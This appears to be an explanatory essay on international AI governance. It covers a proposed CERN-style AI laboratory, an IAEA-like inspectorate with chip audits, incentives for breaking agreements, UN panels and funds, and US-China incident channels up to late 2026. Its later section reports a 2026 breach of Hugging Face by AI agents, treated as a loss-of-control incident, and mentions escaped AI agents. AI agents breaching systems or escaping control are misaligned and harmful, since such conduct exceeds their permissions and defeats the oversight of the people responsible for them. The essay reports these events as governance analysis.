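A joint laboratory suits a best-shot good, such as a difficult discovery. The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by a think tank in Brussels. The laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. That is eight or nine times what CERN's members pay over three years, but less than 1 percent of the industry's forecast spending.

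Most of the initial money would come from the European Union (EU), member governments and private partners. The laboratory would later earn additional money by licensing its models, renting out spare computing power and running projects that companies pay for. Petropoulos and colleagues also want long-term commitments from members, partly because AI chips last only about four years. They note that CERN's members commit to fund it for at least seven years.

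Naming the proposed laboratory after CERN is slightly misleading, because CERN doesn't compete to sell its discoveries. The laboratory would study interpretability and reliability, but it would also build advanced general-purpose models and try to strengthen Europe's economy, which could add another competitor to the AI race. Licence income would also give its managers the same reason companies have to favour research that customers will pay for.

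A laboratory that worked only on safety would avoid much of this. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* identifies two weaknesses in such a project. The laboratory might not get enough access to the companies' best models, and it could draw safety researchers away from those companies. A treaty could address the first by requiring member states to make their companies provide access. The second matters less if the laboratory trains new researchers, but the loss would still be significant in the early years.

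A shared laboratory can also concentrate power. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. This would end the race, but no competitor could restrain whoever controlled the consortium. Under the proposal by Petropoulos and colleagues, member countries would keep ultimate control of the laboratory, with advice from two independent expert boards. Full members would vote and see sensitive work, while partial members would pay less and have less access. This arrangement protects members from one another but gives countries outside the laboratory no vote.

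Europe has not built anything on this scale. Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* complains that the Commission has attached CERN's name to much smaller initiatives.

### An inspectorate

Rules that every developer has to follow are closer to a weakest-link good, so they need inspectors more than they need a laboratory. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency with two jobs: spreading the benefits of AI and checking that states regulate it safely. It would develop in stages:

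1. National safety institutes test frontier models and work together more closely.
2. Governments agree on safeguards at international summits.
3. The agency begins to monitor whether states comply.
4. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

Only states that complied could import the most advanced chips. Belfield's agency could be easier to run than the nuclear one in one respect, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the list of sensitive nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to reply in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. Auditors could do this check without seeing any of the data.

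The plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge data centres. Belfield accepts that it would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made those data centres unnecessary.

The IAEA also has weaknesses as a precedent. Its inspectors check nuclear material that states have declared, and they get wider access only if a state accepts an additional agreement. The agency can report a breach to the UN Security Council but cannot impose penalties. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty also exempts the five recognised nuclear powers from compulsory inspection. An AI inspectorate with the same exemption could not require inspections in the United States or China, the two countries it would most need to inspect.

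Assessed contributions from member states pay for most IAEA inspections, and an AI agency would be wise to fund its inspections the same way. If inspections depended on voluntary contributions, a state could weaken them by giving less after an unwelcome report.

### Breaking out of an agreement

Even good inspections can leave a state free to break the rules openly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an agreement between two blocs, either of which could restart the race. Whether one does depends most on how much leaving first would improve its chance of winning.

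Suppose two blocs agree not to race and expect to share a prize worth 100 equally. If one breaks the agreement, the danger from the renewed race is equivalent to a loss of 15 for it. It should break the agreement only if it would then have more than a 65 percent chance of winning the whole prize. If the danger were equivalent to a loss of 30, the threshold would be 80 percent.

An agreement that relies on inspection alone leaves both blocs with working chips, so one could expel the inspectors and start racing the same day. Chips with built-in limits might reduce that bloc's head start, because it would first have to unlock or replace them. But both sides would have to trust the hardware, and engineers would have to find a design whose limits neither side could secretly disable.

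Barrett's theory implies that an agreement is easier to sustain between two states than among ten, because each of the two can credibly threaten to stop complying if the other does, as in the earlier contract between two developers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, accordingly starts with an executive council of the United States and China. Both would check compliance, and a technical body would maintain the limits on AI research. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could not easily join as a state, but the draft notes that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites through a separate agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

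### Scientific panels and funds

A scientific panel is suited to providing knowledge that every government can use. It costs little because experts mostly review existing research, and the scientists who write the climate panel's reports are unpaid. Its findings are a public good, so governments can read them without contributing. The main weaknesses are politics and timing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that scientists need freedom from political influence, while governments need assessments that consider political realities, and that institutions lose authority when they fail to balance the two.

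A fund suits states that want to follow the rules but can't afford regulators, secure data centres or testing staff. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes a public-private body to spread access to AI, modelled partly on the Global Fund and on Gavi, which finances vaccines. In 2024 a UN advisory body also proposed a global fund for AI, with money and equipment from public and private donors. Both proposals are mainly about access. A fund for remedies would have to reserve money for inspectors and incident response. Otherwise, recipients would reasonably spend the money on AI services their voters could see.

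Voluntary funds can shrink when governments or donors' priorities change. Donors pledged $15.7 billion to the Global Fund in 2022, but only about $11.3 billion in 2025. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that equipment meant for peaceful uses can be put to dangerous ones, and that countries without reliable internet or trained staff may gain little from access to advanced models.

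### What exists in late 2026

Governments have built several forums for discussing AI safety, but none can make a state or a company change its behaviour.

| Arrangement | What it can require | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Nothing | Support staff and experts' time |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Nothing | Meetings |
| Network of national AI institutes | Nothing | Each government pays for its own institute |
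| AI summits | Nothing | The host pays for most of the event |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | No restraint; the channel is still being developed | Officials' time and some loss of secrecy |

The UN General Assembly created the 40-member scientific panel in August 2025 and approved its members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel pointed out in July that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel's report came out a few days before the first Global Dialogue was due to open in Geneva.

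In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined that summer's breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents. The panel wrote in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that stopping the incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable agents. The brief came out within months, which is quick for an international body, but the panel had no power to demand the companies' records or make them change anything.

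The network of institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have tested models together, which helps them agree on methods and avoid repeating one another's work. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name, and the name now refers to measurement, evaluation and science. The institutes' budgets vary widely. Canada set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, while Britain began with £100 million. The institutes depend on their own governments for any legal power over developers.

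The summits have also moved away from binding commitments. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, where China joined the United States and others in recognising the risks of frontier AI. The Seoul summit produced the company pledges described earlier. In Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. More than 80 countries endorsed a voluntary declaration in New Delhi in February 2026. The summits have at least produced some shared knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) grew out of the first summit, and the governments of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers to it.

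The United States and China agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said the talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Each side therefore has a selfish reason to attend, which makes the arrangement more likely to last.

In September the US and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying, in nearly identical words, that they would "exchange views on risks and benefits". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. On 12 November, EconoTimes reported in *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*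 that the channel was still under development and that the governments also planned to exchange testing practices.

An incident channel is a modest but sensible first remedy. It could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, without requiring either country to slow down. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that mistrust and accusations of AI theft remain obstacles. A government may also hesitate to report an incident that reveals a secret model or a weakness in its defences, so the channel will be least reliable for the most embarrassing incidents.

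### Slow institutions and unequal voices

International bodies usually take years to build. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in 1953. It opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't take effect until 1970. Belfield expects the proposed AI institutions to take "years or decades", which may be too long if AI keeps improving at its present rate.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose founding their laboratory under existing EU law to save time. They cite EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing venture, which began operating ten months after it was proposed. But auditors found that it had only 36 staff at the end of 2023 and struggled to hire specialists. A new body can therefore be legally established long before it can do much work. The quickest course is probably to give national institutes shared tasks now and bring them under a treaty later, as Belfield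 suggests.

Small groups, such as a council of two, could also agree faster than the UN's 193 members, but most countries would then have to live with decisions they had no part in. Kenya was the only African member of the institute network when *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) called for an African safety institute with access to enough computing power to test frontier models itself. Without that capacity, a country can take part in decisions and still depend on others to tell it how dangerous a model is.

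Blomquist and colleagues also worry that safety requirements could hold back poorer countries' development. Belfield's two-part agency would offer those countries access to AI in return for accepting inspections, much as the IAEA offers help with peaceful nuclear technology. But the IAEA funds inspections mainly from compulsory contributions and most of its technical help from voluntary ones. States negotiating an AI agency could insist on a single compulsory budget for both.
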